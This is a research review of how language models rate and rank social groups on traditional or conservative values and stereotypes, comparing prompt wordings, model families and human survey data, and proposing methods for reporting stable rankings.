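*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when a prompt names the groups. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that young people in cities use, with words from Surinamese, Moroccan and other languages. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched each Straattaal or standard Dutch word to one of two names, such as Ayoub or Dennis. The team used several wordings and ran each prompt five times.

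The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every Straattaal word went to the name with a migration background and every standard word to the other name. The models' scores rose by 0.36 when the prompt stated openly that the words were Straattaal or Standard Dutch and that the names did or did not suggest a migration background. Saying this made no difference to 40 Dutch people who did a version of the task, but their average was already 0.84, so their scores had little room to rise. They gave completely stereotypical answers in 100 of 160 trials.

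Almost any prompt for ranking groups has to name them, so it probably elicits stereotypes almost as strongly as possible. A prompt that describes the groups instead, with phrases such as "people who grow crops for a living", might produce smaller gaps between groups and more changes in rank.

When the prompt does name a group, there are usually several names to choose from. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) used 18 names for four racial and ethnic groups, including "a Black person" and "an African American". The study gave a model a persona from one group and a short account of an emotional event, then had it predict how strongly the person in the account, who was from the same group or another one, felt the emotion. Llama 3.1 8B predicted stronger emotion when the persona and the person belonged to the same group,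 and this pattern held across the different names.

Some names were exceptions within their groups. "Latina" produced the highest predictions of any name for the person in the story, perhaps because it also identifies her as a woman, and stereotypes portray women as emotional. A label can bring in a second group, so "nuns" is not a neutral substitute for "Catholics", and "ranchers" may suggest a region and a political party that "farmers" does not.

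Hou's team repeated the experiment with seven prompt settings, which makes it one of the more thorough tests of group differences under changing prompts. They varied the persona instruction, the scale and the way the story was told. The table shows how much higher the predictions were within groups than between them, in standard deviations:

| Groups | Llama 3.1 8B, lowest and highest | Llama 3.1 70B, lowest and highest |
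|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 1.41 to 2.18 | 0.19 to 0.79 |
| Nationality | 1.60 to 3.78 | −0.07 to 0.50 |
| Religion | 1.70 to 2.30 | −1.20 to 0.10 |

In the smaller Llama model, the gap between groups changed size across prompts but never direction, even though the average prediction for race and ethnicity ranged from 32 to 58 out of 100. In the larger model, the gaps were mostly small, and their direction depended on the prompt for religion and nationality. Replacing the 0–100 scale with a 0–10 scale had little effect in the smaller model. An instruction to follow the persona strictly had a larger effect, and for religion it moved the two models' gaps in opposite directions.

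These figures concern predicted emotions, not traditional values, but it is plausible that only strong contrasts can withstand rewording on other scales too. Similarly, in *Think Again!* (2025), newer models took more progressive positions than older ones from the same family under every prompting technique tried.

The point of view has a larger effect, at least on how favourable the answers are. Oldenhof and colleagues had their seven models rate Straattaal and Standard Dutch from 0 to 100 on several scales, answering as someone who uses Straattaal, as someone who doesn't, or with no such instruction. The table shows how much the difference between the two varieties changed when the model answered as an outsider instead of an insider:

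| Scale | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Negative–positive | 68 |
| From the Randstad (the urban west of the country) or not | 41 |
| Male–female | 22 |
| Young–old | 14 |
| Low–high social class | 14 |
| With or without a migration background | 13 |

When prompted to answer as insiders, the models rated Straattaal more favourably than Standard Dutch. The corresponding difference between human participants who did and did not use Straattaal was only about 21 points, so the models greatly exaggerated it. Most of the models' answers about who speaks Straattaal changed much less than their ratings of how good it is.

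If the same is true of tradition, asking a model to answer as a Catholic would change how favourably it describes Catholics more than how traditional it rates them. But even a 13-point shift would be enough to reorder many groups that are close together in the ranking.

When the prompt specified no point of view, the favourability ratings were 12 points from the outsider's ratings and 56 from the insider's. Leaving out the point of view therefore produced something close to an outsider's opinion rather than a neutral answer. A prompt that asks only "How traditional are Catholics?" may have the same default, which is a good reason to specify whose view the model should give.

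### A ranking that disappeared

We found no study that reports the highest and lowest groups on a traditional or conservative scale under two or more prompt versions, though one may exist. The closest is another experiment by Khan and colleagues, which ranks countries by how much GPT-4o values their people's lives.

Khan's team was following up an earlier study, which had forced GPT-4o to choose and found that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and those above lives in the United States. The team had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 countries, in both orders and three times over, and averaged each country's results. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" every time. All 11 countries scored exactly 0.50, so no rank correlation with the four-point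 results could be calculated.

Khan and colleagues conclude that answers like these result largely from how researchers ask, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. "No preference" is clearly the proper answer to a question about the worth of lives, and a model could have learned to give it whether or not it has a leaning. Forcing a choice could expose that leaning or turn a trivial difference into a ranking, and we can't tell which happened from the answers to either prompt.

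"Equally traditional" is less obviously a way to avoid controversy, since few people would object to rating the Amish as more traditional than atheists. A model might still choose it when comparing farmers with plumbers. Including the option in one version of the prompt would show which differences the model reports when it isn't forced to choose. A group that ranks last only under forced choice shouldn't be called the least traditional without that qualification.

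### A procedure for reporting the top and bottom

The evidence supports a procedure with four steps:

1. Write all the prompt versions before running any of them, and decide which ones ask the same question.
2. Run every version many times for each group, with the model's usual randomness switched on.
3. Calculate an interval for each group's rank.
4. Name a group as top or bottom only if it stays there in every version that asks the same question.

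Fixing the prompt versions in advance prevents a researcher from trying prompts until a favoured group ranks first. Khan's team recommends registering the plan publicly, as many social scientists do. Testing every combination of eight choices with two settings each takes 256 versions, or 409,600 questions with 80 groups and 20 runs. Starting from one default version and changing a single choice at a time takes only nine versions and 14,400 questions, but it misses combined effects like those of reasons and randomness. Testing a random selection of the 256 combinations, such as 30 of them, is a reasonable compromise.

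Prompt versions that ask different questions need separate rankings, because a single average can hide opposite results. In the Straattaal study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet appeared to favour Standard Dutch by an average of only 6 points across all the points of view, a difference that could be due to chance. That average combined an insider's praise with an outsider's disapproval. Averaging "traditional" and "conservative" would misplace left-wing religious believers in the same way.

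The number of runs needed depends on how close the groups' scores are. In the invented example, 20 runs easily separate artists from atheists within each version, but a 2-point lead would need about 50 runs per group to be distinguishable from noise. Libovický found that survey comparisons needed about 100 samples to become stable, while most earlier studies had used between one and ten. Repeats at the least random setting don't count, because their near-identical answers make the score look more precise than it is.

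To get an interval for a rank, the researcher draws 20 scores at random from a group's 20 runs, allowing repeats, and averages them. After doing this for every group, the researcher ranks the new averages. A thousand repetitions give a thousand ranks per group, and the middle 95 per cent of them form the interval. For the invented example, the intervals would be about as follows:

| Group | Version 1 | Version 2 | Range across both |
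|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | 1 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Catholics | 2 | 3 | 2–3 |
| Farmers | 3 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Nurses | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Artists | 5 | 6 | 5–6 |
| Atheists | 6 | 5 | 5–6 |

No group is securely first or last. The researcher can still report that the Amish, Catholics and farmers are the three most traditional groups in both versions, and that artists and atheists are the two least traditional. In a list of eighty groups, perhaps six would stay among the ten most traditional under every version while the group in first place kept changing. The researcher should then publish those six names without numbering them.

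## Comparing rankings across model families

The six groups that stay in one model's top ten under every prompt version may be absent from another model's top ten. A researcher has to rule out simpler explanations before attributing such a difference to the models themselves.

Both models in a comparison should get the same prompt versions and rate the same groups. If one model refuses to rate a group, the researcher should drop that group from both rankings, because omitting it from only one would move every group below it up by one place in that ranking. Comparing ranks is safer than comparing scores, since models use rating scales differently.

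A difference between models also has to be larger than the difference a new prompt makes within each of them. Suppose two models each rank eighty groups with two prompt versions, with these invented results:

| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Model A: version 1 and version 2 | 0.70 |
| Model B: version 1 and version 2 | 0.74 |
| Version 1: model A and model B | 0.72 |
| Version 2: model A and model B | 0.71 |

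The models agree with each other about as well as each agrees with itself, so there is little reason to say that they rank the groups differently. There would be reason to say so if the last two values were 0.45. Conclusions about a *family*, meaning the models of one company, also require several models from each company, because models from the same company can differ.

### Thirty-four Chinese regions in six models

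*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* tested how three Chinese and three American models rate people from each of China's 34 provincial-level regions. It used the same Chinese prompts for every model and averaged the ratings over five runs. The ratings covered warmth (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and competence (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition). They can show how closely model families agree on a ranking, but not which groups the models consider conservative, because none of the traits measured tradition or conservatism.

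The models' rankings were largely similar. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.76 for warmth (ranging from 0.59 to 0.87) and 0.88 for competence (0.80 to 0.94). Their scores were less alike. For example, Qwen3.7-Plus gave Shanghai 3.0 for friendliness and GLM-5.2 gave it 2.1, but neither model gave any region a lower score.

The agreement is weaker at the ends of the rankings. Averaging the published trait scores for each region gives these extremes, with ties listed together:

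| Model | Warmest | Least warm | Most competent | Least competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Inner Mongolia | Shanghai, Hong Kong | Fujian, Guangdong | Tibet |
| GLM-5.2 | Sichuan | Shanghai | Zhejiang | Hainan |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Shandong | Shanghai | Zhejiang, Hong Kong | Tibet |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Tibet | Shanghai, Hong Kong, Jiangxi, Henan | Hong Kong | Tibet |
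| GPT-5.4 | Sichuan | Shanghai, Hong Kong | Hong Kong | Hainan |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Shandong | Hubei | Zhejiang | Jilin, Heilongjiang |

Shanghai ranks last for warmth, alone or tied, in five of the six models, but no region ranks first in more than two. Even for competence, where the correlations are very high, the last-ranked region differs between models. Some of these rankings depend on tiny gaps. For example, GPT-5.4 puts Hainan below Tibet by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

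The researchers repeated the ratings in English to see whether the language of the prompt mattered. Each model's English and Chinese rankings correlated at 0.75 or more, and the paper concludes that its findings are robust. Ranks are useful here because GLM-5.2's average competence score fell by 0.74 points in English, but the order of the groups stayed mostly the same.

But GLM-5.2 also fails the check against prompt effects. Its Chinese and English rankings correlated at 0.75 for warmth, whereas its Chinese ranking correlated at 0.81 to 0.87 with those of the other five models. Competence showed the same pattern, at 0.83 compared with 0.89 to 0.94. Switching languages therefore changed GLM-5.2's ranking more than switching to another company's model did. For competence, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each correlated at more than 0.90 with themselves across languages but at 0.86 with each other,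 so the two models may really differ a little. Language was the only prompt change the study tested.

The six models don't split into two groups by country of origin. For warmth, the average correlation was 0.83 among the Chinese models, 0.76 between a Chinese and an American model, and 0.68 among the American models, so the American models agreed slightly more with the Chinese models than with one another.

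In all six models, regions that scored higher on warmth tended to score lower on competence. The correlations ranged from −0.56 in Gemini to −0.16 in GPT-5.4, the only one that wasn't statistically significant. Human stereotypes often show the same trade-off.

The competence rankings also followed regional GDP, with an average correlation of 0.81 across the 31 mainland regions. The models may agree on competence partly because they all learned which regions have large economies. No equally familiar statistic measures how traditional nurses or plumbers are, so model families could well agree less on that scale.

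A second part of the study had the models choose between two candidates who differed only in their home region. Models from different families could make opposite choices even when they had rated regional groups in nearly the same way. Both GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus rated people from Beijing as far more competent than people from Xinjiang. But when choosing a student for an international exchange, GLM-5.2 picked students from Xinjiang in all of their comparisons and students from Beijing in 15 per cent of theirs. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the figures were 18 per cent for Xinjiang and 94 per cent for Beijing. GLM-5.2 may favour students from regions with fewer opportunities, though the study didn't test this.

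### Associations in stories

*StereoTales* covers more models, 23 from ten companies, and includes religion and politics. The models wrote short stories from prompts that each fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as religion or occupation, and a situation, such as a family dinner or a political rally. Three small models, two of them also among the 23, then extracted the character's other characteristics from the roughly 650,000 stories.

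The study measures the strength of an association by its "lift":

lift = P(conservative | works in agriculture) / P(conservative)

If 10 per cent of all characters were conservative, but 25 per cent of those who work in agriculture were, the lift would be 2.5. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. These are some of the results on religion and politics:

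| Characteristic in the prompt | Characteristic that became more common | Models, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | Single | 18 |
| Trades and manual labour | Christian | 18 |
| Agriculture | Conservative | 17 |
| Christian | Basic education | 12 |
| Business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 |

The link between agriculture and conservatism is the closest of these to a ranking on conservative values. All the Google and Alibaba models showed it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did too, but Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 did not. OpenAI's models were also split four to two. A lift of 1.9 counts as no association, so some of these splits may reflect very small differences.

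The study also counted harmful associations, meaning those that a panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom typically rated at least 4 out of 5 for reinforcing a harmful stereotype. The counts varied within companies as well as between them:

| Company | Models | Fewest | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 21 | 38 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 22 | 33 |
| Mistral | 2 | 27 | 28 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 33 | 44 |
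| Google | 4 | 35 | 45 |

Google's models tended to have higher counts than OpenAI's, but Anthropic's ranged from below OpenAI's lowest count into Google's range. The researchers didn't test these differences for significance because there were so few models per company.

The paper describes the associations as largely shared across models, but it gives the share of harmful associations that appeared in at least half the models as 25 per cent in one place and 20 per cent in another. By either figure, most appeared in fewer than half the models, though the strict cut-off probably understates the overlap.

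When a model produced a harmful association, about half the time it did so in only one or two of the ten languages. Others appeared in more languages, and the link from conservative to retired appeared in all ten. The distribution of harmful associations across languages did not differ significantly between models, so which stereotypes appear may depend more on the language of the prompt than on the company that made the model.

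The portrayal of Christians can vary greatly with the language of the story. In English stories, 46 per cent of Christian characters came from South or Central America and 42 per cent worked in trades or manual labour. In Spanish and Portuguese stories, they were mostly working-class Latin Americans. In all seven languages where the researchers treated Christianity as the majority religion, the typical Christian character had a low income, a basic education and conservative politics. In Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, Christian characters were mostly native-born and lacked this combination.

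The English figures partly reflect a pattern across all the English stories, since 37 per cent of all English characters with a known origin were also Latin American. Some of the situations, such as applying for food stamps, would have made characters poorer. Still, a model that ranks "Christians" as more conservative in English than in Hindi may be describing different people in each language. Comparing two model families only in English would not reveal this.

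*StereoTales* doesn't rank groups, but its stories and recorded characteristics are public. For each model, a researcher could calculate the share of conservative characters in each religion and line of work, then sort the results. This would give rankings for 23 fairly recent models, although many stories probably don't reveal the character's politics.

### Shared text and later training

A plausible explanation for the agreement between families is that companies train their models on much of the same public text. If most of that text describes farmers as conservative, models from different companies will learn the same association. *StereoTales* suggests this explanation, along with similar methods of later training, but doesn't test it.

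After this first stage, companies train a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, a step often called alignment. Companies make different choices in this step, which could make their models' rankings differ more. But if they all discourage the same kinds of answers, the rankings could become more similar.

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared six open models before and after alignment. In one experiment, each model answered as 1,322 real survey respondents, giving four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. The results exclude the smaller Gemma model, which mostly gave only one word.

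Both the human respondents and the unaligned models used more negative and extreme words for Republicans than for Democrats. Alignment greatly reduced this gap, but also made the models less like the people they were imitating. Across both parties, the aligned models used more positive and less extreme words. These results concern how favourable the words were, so they don't show that alignment changed how conservative either party seemed.

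A simpler experiment suggests that alignment affects models' answers about some groups more than others. Lyman and colleagues gave the models an identity and an attitude, such as a Christian who dislikes atheists, and asked for that person's opinion. Aligned models gave an opinion about as often as unaligned models when the groups were political parties, but much less often when the groups were people with different favourite colours. Uneven effects like this could reorder a ranking that mixes parties with religions and occupations.

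Some of the differences between the aligned and unaligned versions may come from the wording of the prompts, as in the comparison of Llama 3 with ChatGPT and Mixtral. The two versions needed different prompts because unaligned models tend to continue an instruction instead of following it.

The main results are also averages over the models, so they can't show whether alignment pushes families apart. To find out, a researcher could have all the unaligned versions rank the same groups, calculate the correlation between each pair of models' rankings, then repeat this with the aligned versions. Lower correlations among the aligned versions would mean alignment had pushed the families apart.

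### Does a secular model rank groups differently?

Models also differ in the values their own answers favour. In 2026, The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 models, and most landed on the half of the survey's map that represents self-expression and individualism. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. Here too, two models from one company can be farther apart than models from rival companies, though question wording could explain some of the distance.

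No published study seems to have tested whether a model's own leaning changes how it ranks groups. A secular model could rate religious groups as especially traditional, as a secular person might. Its leaning might instead affect only how favourably it describes traditional groups, or raise every group's "traditional" score equally, and neither effect would change the ranking.

A first test could use the same 25 models. For each one, a researcher would record its position on the secular axis and how much more traditional it rates religious groups, such as Catholics and Muslims, than groups such as farmers. If this gap tends to be larger in more secular models, their secular leaning may affect the ratings. With 25 independent models, a correlation would have to be about 0.4 or stronger to be distinguishable from chance. The threshold would be higher here because models from the same company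 aren't independent.

A better test would use two copies of one open model. The researcher would train one copy to give secular answers to the survey and the other to give traditional answers, without mentioning any of the groups in the training, and then have both copies rank the groups. Since the copies would otherwise be the same, a difference between their rankings larger than the usual effect of rewording the prompt would be good evidence that a model's own values influence its ranking.

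## Checking the ranking against surveys and human judgements

A ranking that holds across prompts and model families can still be wrong, because models that learned from the same text can share its mistakes. Checking it requires data from people. Researchers can ask farmers how traditional they are to test whether the model describes farmers correctly, or ask other people how traditional farmers are to test whether it reproduces the stereotype. Cao's human ratings of 25 American groups measure stereotypes, so a model could match them perfectly and still be wrong about the groups.

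In this invented example, all scores run from 0 (modern) to 100 (traditional):

| Group | Members about themselves | Other people about the group | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| Plumbers | 52 | 60 | 66 |
| Nurses | 52 | 50 | 50 |
| Artists | 44 | 30 | 20 |

The model orders the groups exactly as other people do, so Kendall's tau between those two columns is 1. It also puts farmers above artists, as the members' own answers do, but by 60 points instead of 16, which exaggerates a real difference. Plumbers and nurses describe themselves as equally traditional, so the model's 16-point difference between them is invented.

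A rank correlation ignores the distances between groups, so a researcher can measure exaggeration by fitting a straight line that predicts the model's scores from the human ones. A slope above 1 means the model exaggerates the distances, and a slope between 0 and 1 means it compresses them. Here the slope is 3.75 against the members' own answers but only 1.45 against other people's, so most of the exaggeration is already in the human stereotype.

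Members' own answers aren't a perfect standard either. Farmers whose neighbours are all very traditional may compare themselves with those neighbours and choose a number near the middle of the scale.

Comparisons with real data also show that models can get the direction of a difference right but the scale wrong. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), GPT-4 filled in a short personality test as an American or a South Korean. It reproduced the differences between the two countries on all five traits, but its ratings were higher on average and varied less than people's.

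Predicting individuals is harder. *SocioBench* (2025) used records of more than 480,000 respondents to an international survey programme and found that models were only 30 to 40 per cent accurate when simulating individual people. Models could still rank groups correctly, because a model that guesses badly about individual Catholics and atheists may be right about the difference between their averages.

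### Political parties and the representativeness heuristic

Exaggeration can come from a mental shortcut called the representativeness heuristic. People who use it give too much weight to traits that are more common in a group than elsewhere, even if those traits are rare within the group. For example, only about 10 per cent of people of Irish descent have red hair, but under 2 per cent of people worldwide do, so red hair comes to mind as typically Irish.

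Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether language models exaggerate American political parties in this way. Jeoung also led the work on STEREOMAP. For a given answer to a survey question, the team defines representativeness as a ratio:

R(answer) = P(answer | Republicans) / P(answer | Democrats)

If 30 per cent of Republicans and 10 per cent of Democrats choose an answer, its R is 3. The answer is distinctive of Republicans, although most of them don't choose it.

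The questions came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. Respondents placed themselves on ten political scales, nine of them with seven points, and also said where they would place each party. The researchers then had six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, place the parties. These are average positions on the scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative):

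| Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party supporters about themselves | 3.46 | 5.11 | 1.65 |
| Respondents about the parties | 2.95 | 5.19 | 2.24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.42 | 6.00 | 3.58 |

Republicans are more conservative than Democrats in every source. The gap between the parties is more than twice as wide in GPT-3.5's answers as in supporters' own answers. Llama 2 also exaggerates the gap, but slightly less than people do. People are nearly right about Republicans and mainly exaggerate how liberal Democrats are.

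To compare exaggeration across questions, the team calculated a value called gamma, which for Republicans amounts to:

gamma = (predicted position − supporters' own position) / gap between the two parties' supporters

A gamma of 0 means no exaggeration. For GPT-3.5 on this scale, gamma is (6.00 − 5.11) / 1.65, or 0.54, compared with 0.05 for people. Averaged over the ten questions, gamma was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models.

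These averages make people look worse than they usually were. On women's rights, the two parties' supporters differed by only 0.27 points, so an error of less than a point gave people a gamma above 3. The medians, calculated from the results for each question, are 0.12 for people, 0.73 for GPT-4 and 1.35 for GPT-3.5.

The models may exaggerate less than they appear to. Supporters described themselves, while the models placed "Republicans" or "Democrats", which could mean the parties' politicians. Those politicians may be further from the centre than their voters. The survey data also seem to pool decades of elections, while a model may be describing the parties as they are now. Comparing the models' placements with where people place the parties mostly removes the difference in who is described, but not the difference in dates.

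On a moral questionnaire, all four models with detailed results overestimated how much Republicans care about loyalty, but three of them underestimated how much Republicans care about purity. A model's answers about one binding foundation therefore don't reliably predict its errors on another.

It is less certain that the heuristic causes the exaggeration. The best evidence that it does comes from comparing two questions. On defence spending, the most common answer among Republicans was 4, the middle of the scale, but their most distinctive answer was 6 (R = 2.36). On the liberal–conservative scale, 6 was both the most common and the most distinctive answer. If models overweight distinctive answers, they should exaggerate more on defence, and all four models in this comparison did. GPT-4, for instance, placed Republicans 1.36 points too high on defence and 0.89 points too high on the liberal–conservative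 scale.

But these errors put Republicans at almost exactly 6 on both scales. GPT-4 might have given the most distinctive answer each time, or it might answer 6 whenever a question calls for a conservative position. Two questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Prompts meant to reduce exaggeration

People who learn that they are using a mental shortcut can often correct for it, so Jeoung and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. One explained the heuristic before the question, another asked for reasons, and the last showed the model its first answer and asked for a revision in light of the heuristic. They measured the effect with kappa:

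kappa = (largest ratio of Republican to Democratic answers in the model's output) / (share of real Republicans who gave that answer)

A high kappa means that the model almost always gives Republicans an answer that it almost never gives Democrats, although few real Republicans chose it. The table shows averages over the ten political questions:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Reasons | Revision |
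|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

The paper concludes that such prompts can partly reduce stereotyping. The drops for GPT-4 and Llama 2 are large, but they may come mostly from the number of runs, because the team adds one to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose a model places Republicans at 6 in every run and never places Democrats there. The ratio is 21 to 1 with 20 runs but only 6 to 1 with five, although the answers are just as stereotyped.

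About 37 per cent of Republicans placed themselves at 6 on the liberal–conservative scale, so kappa would be about 57 with 20 runs and 16 with five. On this question, the paper reports values for GPT-4 of 56.65 with the ordinary prompt and 16.18 with either the warning or the reasons. Many other values in the detailed results fall by the same factor of 3.5. Using five runs for the altered prompts would explain these figures almost exactly, although the paper describes 20 runs per model and doesn't mention a smaller number for those prompts.

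The three prompts may therefore do little to reduce exaggeration. A better test would compare the parties' average positions under each prompt, using equal numbers of runs. This would also suit a ranking on traditional values, because those positions determine the groups' order and the distances between them.

### Differences that models invent

In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) tested what happens when there is hardly any real difference to exaggerate. They used four Rorschach inkblots and eight abstract artworks, which have no agreed meaning. Each of 300 people looked at four of the pictures and named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind.

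Other participants guessed what members of two contrasting groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, would say. There were five such pairs, with 300 participants for each. GPT-4o mini and a small Llama 3.2 model answered as a member of each group and also guessed what its members would say.

The researchers then gave each list of words to a language model, which had to work out which of the two groups it belonged to. Guessing at random would be right half the time. These are the results for two of the pairs, with GPT-4o mini sorting the lists:

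| Source of the words | Republicans or Democrats | City or country people |
|---|---|---|
| People answering for themselves | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o mini answering as a member | 50.5% | 55.6% |
| People guessing about the groups | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4o mini guessing about the groups | 90.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.2 guessing about the groups | 79.3% | 95.0% |

Republicans' and Democrats' own words were impossible to tell apart by this method. People's guesses about the two parties were somewhat easier to tell apart, and the models' guesses were much easier. For all five pairs, both models' guesses separated the groups more sharply than people's did, including when Llama sorted the lists.

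Zhao and colleagues describe people's guesses as exaggeration, because they stayed fairly close to the words people actually gave. They call the models' guesses "stereotype hallucination", because these had little to do with either people's own words or the models' answers when responding as group members.

However, the design encouraged people and models to invent differences, because the prompt for the guessing task falsely stated that research had found significant differences between the groups. The sorting model also relies on its own stereotypes, so it could miss real differences that don't match them, and it may be especially good at recognising another model's stereotypes.

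When prompted to answer as a Republican, GPT-4o mini used words nearly indistinguishable from those it used as a Democrat, yet it described the two groups as seeing very different things. A persona's score on Tradition could similarly differ from the model's direct rating of the group.

Models have far more information about how traditional farmers are than about what farmers see in an inkblot. They are probably more likely to make up ratings for groups such as nurses and plumbers, whose values people seldom write about. To check for this, a researcher can include pairs of groups that score almost the same in surveys and see how far apart the model places them.

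### Invented people compared with the population

Researchers can also have a model invent individual members of a group and compare them with the real population. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write 200-word descriptions of people, such as "a Hispanic man", and list each person's politics, religion and other characteristics. Each model wrote 50 descriptions per group, and the team compared the results with US surveys.

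The models made nearly everyone liberal. The table shows the percentage of each group that two of the models described as conservative. The survey percentages are approximate and follow from the effect sizes in the paper:

| Group | US surveys | Command R+ | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 33 | 60 | 4 |
| Hispanic | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Asian | 12 | 2 | 0 |

Command R+ puts the three groups in the same order as the surveys but widens the gap between white and Asian people from 21 points to 58. GPT-4o mini narrows the gap to 4 points, or two descriptions out of 50. Neither model described any Black person as conservative. The table leaves out Black people because their implied survey percentages for the three political categories add up to only about 69, which suggests an error in the reference data.

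A model that always picks the most common characteristic would exaggerate differences even if it had no political leaning. If 60 per cent of a group were Christian, it might make all 50 people Christian. This can't explain the results on politics. GPT-4o mini made 96 per cent of white people liberal, although liberals were the smallest of the three categories among white Americans, at about 26 per cent.

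Wang and colleagues suggest that the people who rate answers during training may pass on their own politics to the models. The prompt may also have contributed, because it asked for the person's sexual orientation. The models described far more people as gay or bisexual than surveys show, which may have made them more likely to describe people as liberal.

Baby Boomers, the generation born from 1946 to 1964, were the main exception. Llama 3.1 70B portrayed all of them as conservative, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90 per cent and Command R+ 78 per cent, but GPT-4o mini only 18 per cent. About a quarter of Baby Boomers are liberal in the surveys, so the first three models exaggerated the group's conservatism, while GPT-4o mini portrayed it as mostly liberal.

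The results for religion were just as uniform. GPT-4o mini made every white, Black and Hispanic character Christian and 98 per cent of Asian characters Buddhist. None of its Asian characters were Christian, compared with about 38 per cent of Asian Americans in the reference data. All four models made every Baby Boomer character Christian.

Replacing the group's label with first names greatly changed the religions that GPT-4o mini assigned. With typically white names, it made 80 per cent of the people Jewish and only 4 per cent Christian. The team chose names that were unusually specific to one ethnic group among babies in New York City, and some were probably common in the city's Jewish communities. The names therefore seem to have described a narrower group than "white", so comparing these results with all white Americans would be misleading.

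Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every request that explicitly described a white person and half of those that explicitly described a Black person, which would leave gaps in a ranking of ethnic groups.

### Moral values in 48 countries

The broadest comparison with people's own answers is a study of 48 countries by Zewail, Mohammad Atari and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the published version uses data from 90,802 people, who rated moral statements from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted the answers to reflect each country's mix of ages and sexes.

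The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for each estimate ten times, which produced 103,680 answers, and also tested Llama models and Gemini Pro.

To measure the total error for a country, they treated the six moral values as coordinates and calculated the distance between the model's estimate and the survey average:

distance = √( (model − people)² for care + … + (model − people)² for purity )

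The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Besides purity, the models underestimated equality in most countries, especially less Western ones, and tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries.

The distance alone doesn't show how a ranking would change, because squaring removes the direction of each error. A model that rates a country half a point too high on every value gets the same distance as one that rates it half a point too low. Suppose people in one country average 3.9 on purity and people in another average 3.2. If a model underestimates the first average by 0.9 and the second by 0.1, its scores are 3.0 and 3.1, and the countries change places. Errors like these shrink or reverse a real difference, unlike those that exaggerate the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

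To check whether prompting in English caused the underestimates, the researchers collected answers from another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated moral values in the non-Western populations. A comparison based on a different theory of morality, with data from 63 countries, gave a similar result.

The main survey took place online, so its participants may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than others in their countries. If they are also less traditional, the real averages for purity could be higher than the survey's, and the models' underestimates even larger. Zewail concludes in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models.

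### Whose judgement to use

When the ranking is compared with stereotypes instead of self-reports, the result also depends on who judged the groups. *SODAPOP* (An, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared a model's associations to the ratings Cao's team collected, separating the raters by race and gender.

The researchers used a version of BERT trained to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations. They changed the name of the person in each question to one typical of Black women, white women or white men, and generated thousands of wrong answers. If the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" more often when the name was typical of a Black woman, it associated that word more strongly with Black women. Three of the researchers then matched the words to the ABC model's scales without knowing which group each word came from.

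The model ranked Black and white women relative to each other on 15 of the 16 scales. Its order matched white raters' views of Black and white people on 12 scales and Black raters' views on nine. The model would therefore seem more accurate if most of the raters were white. The comparison is rough because the model results used women's names, while the human ratings covered Black and white people in general.

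The raters' agreement varied among the four Beliefs scales:

| Scale | White raters: Black people are more … | Black raters: Black people are more … | Model: Black women are more … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional–modern | traditional | traditional | traditional |
| Religious–science-oriented | religious | religious | religious |
| Conventional–alternative | conventional | alternative | alternative |
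| Conservative–liberal | liberal | conservative | no matching words |

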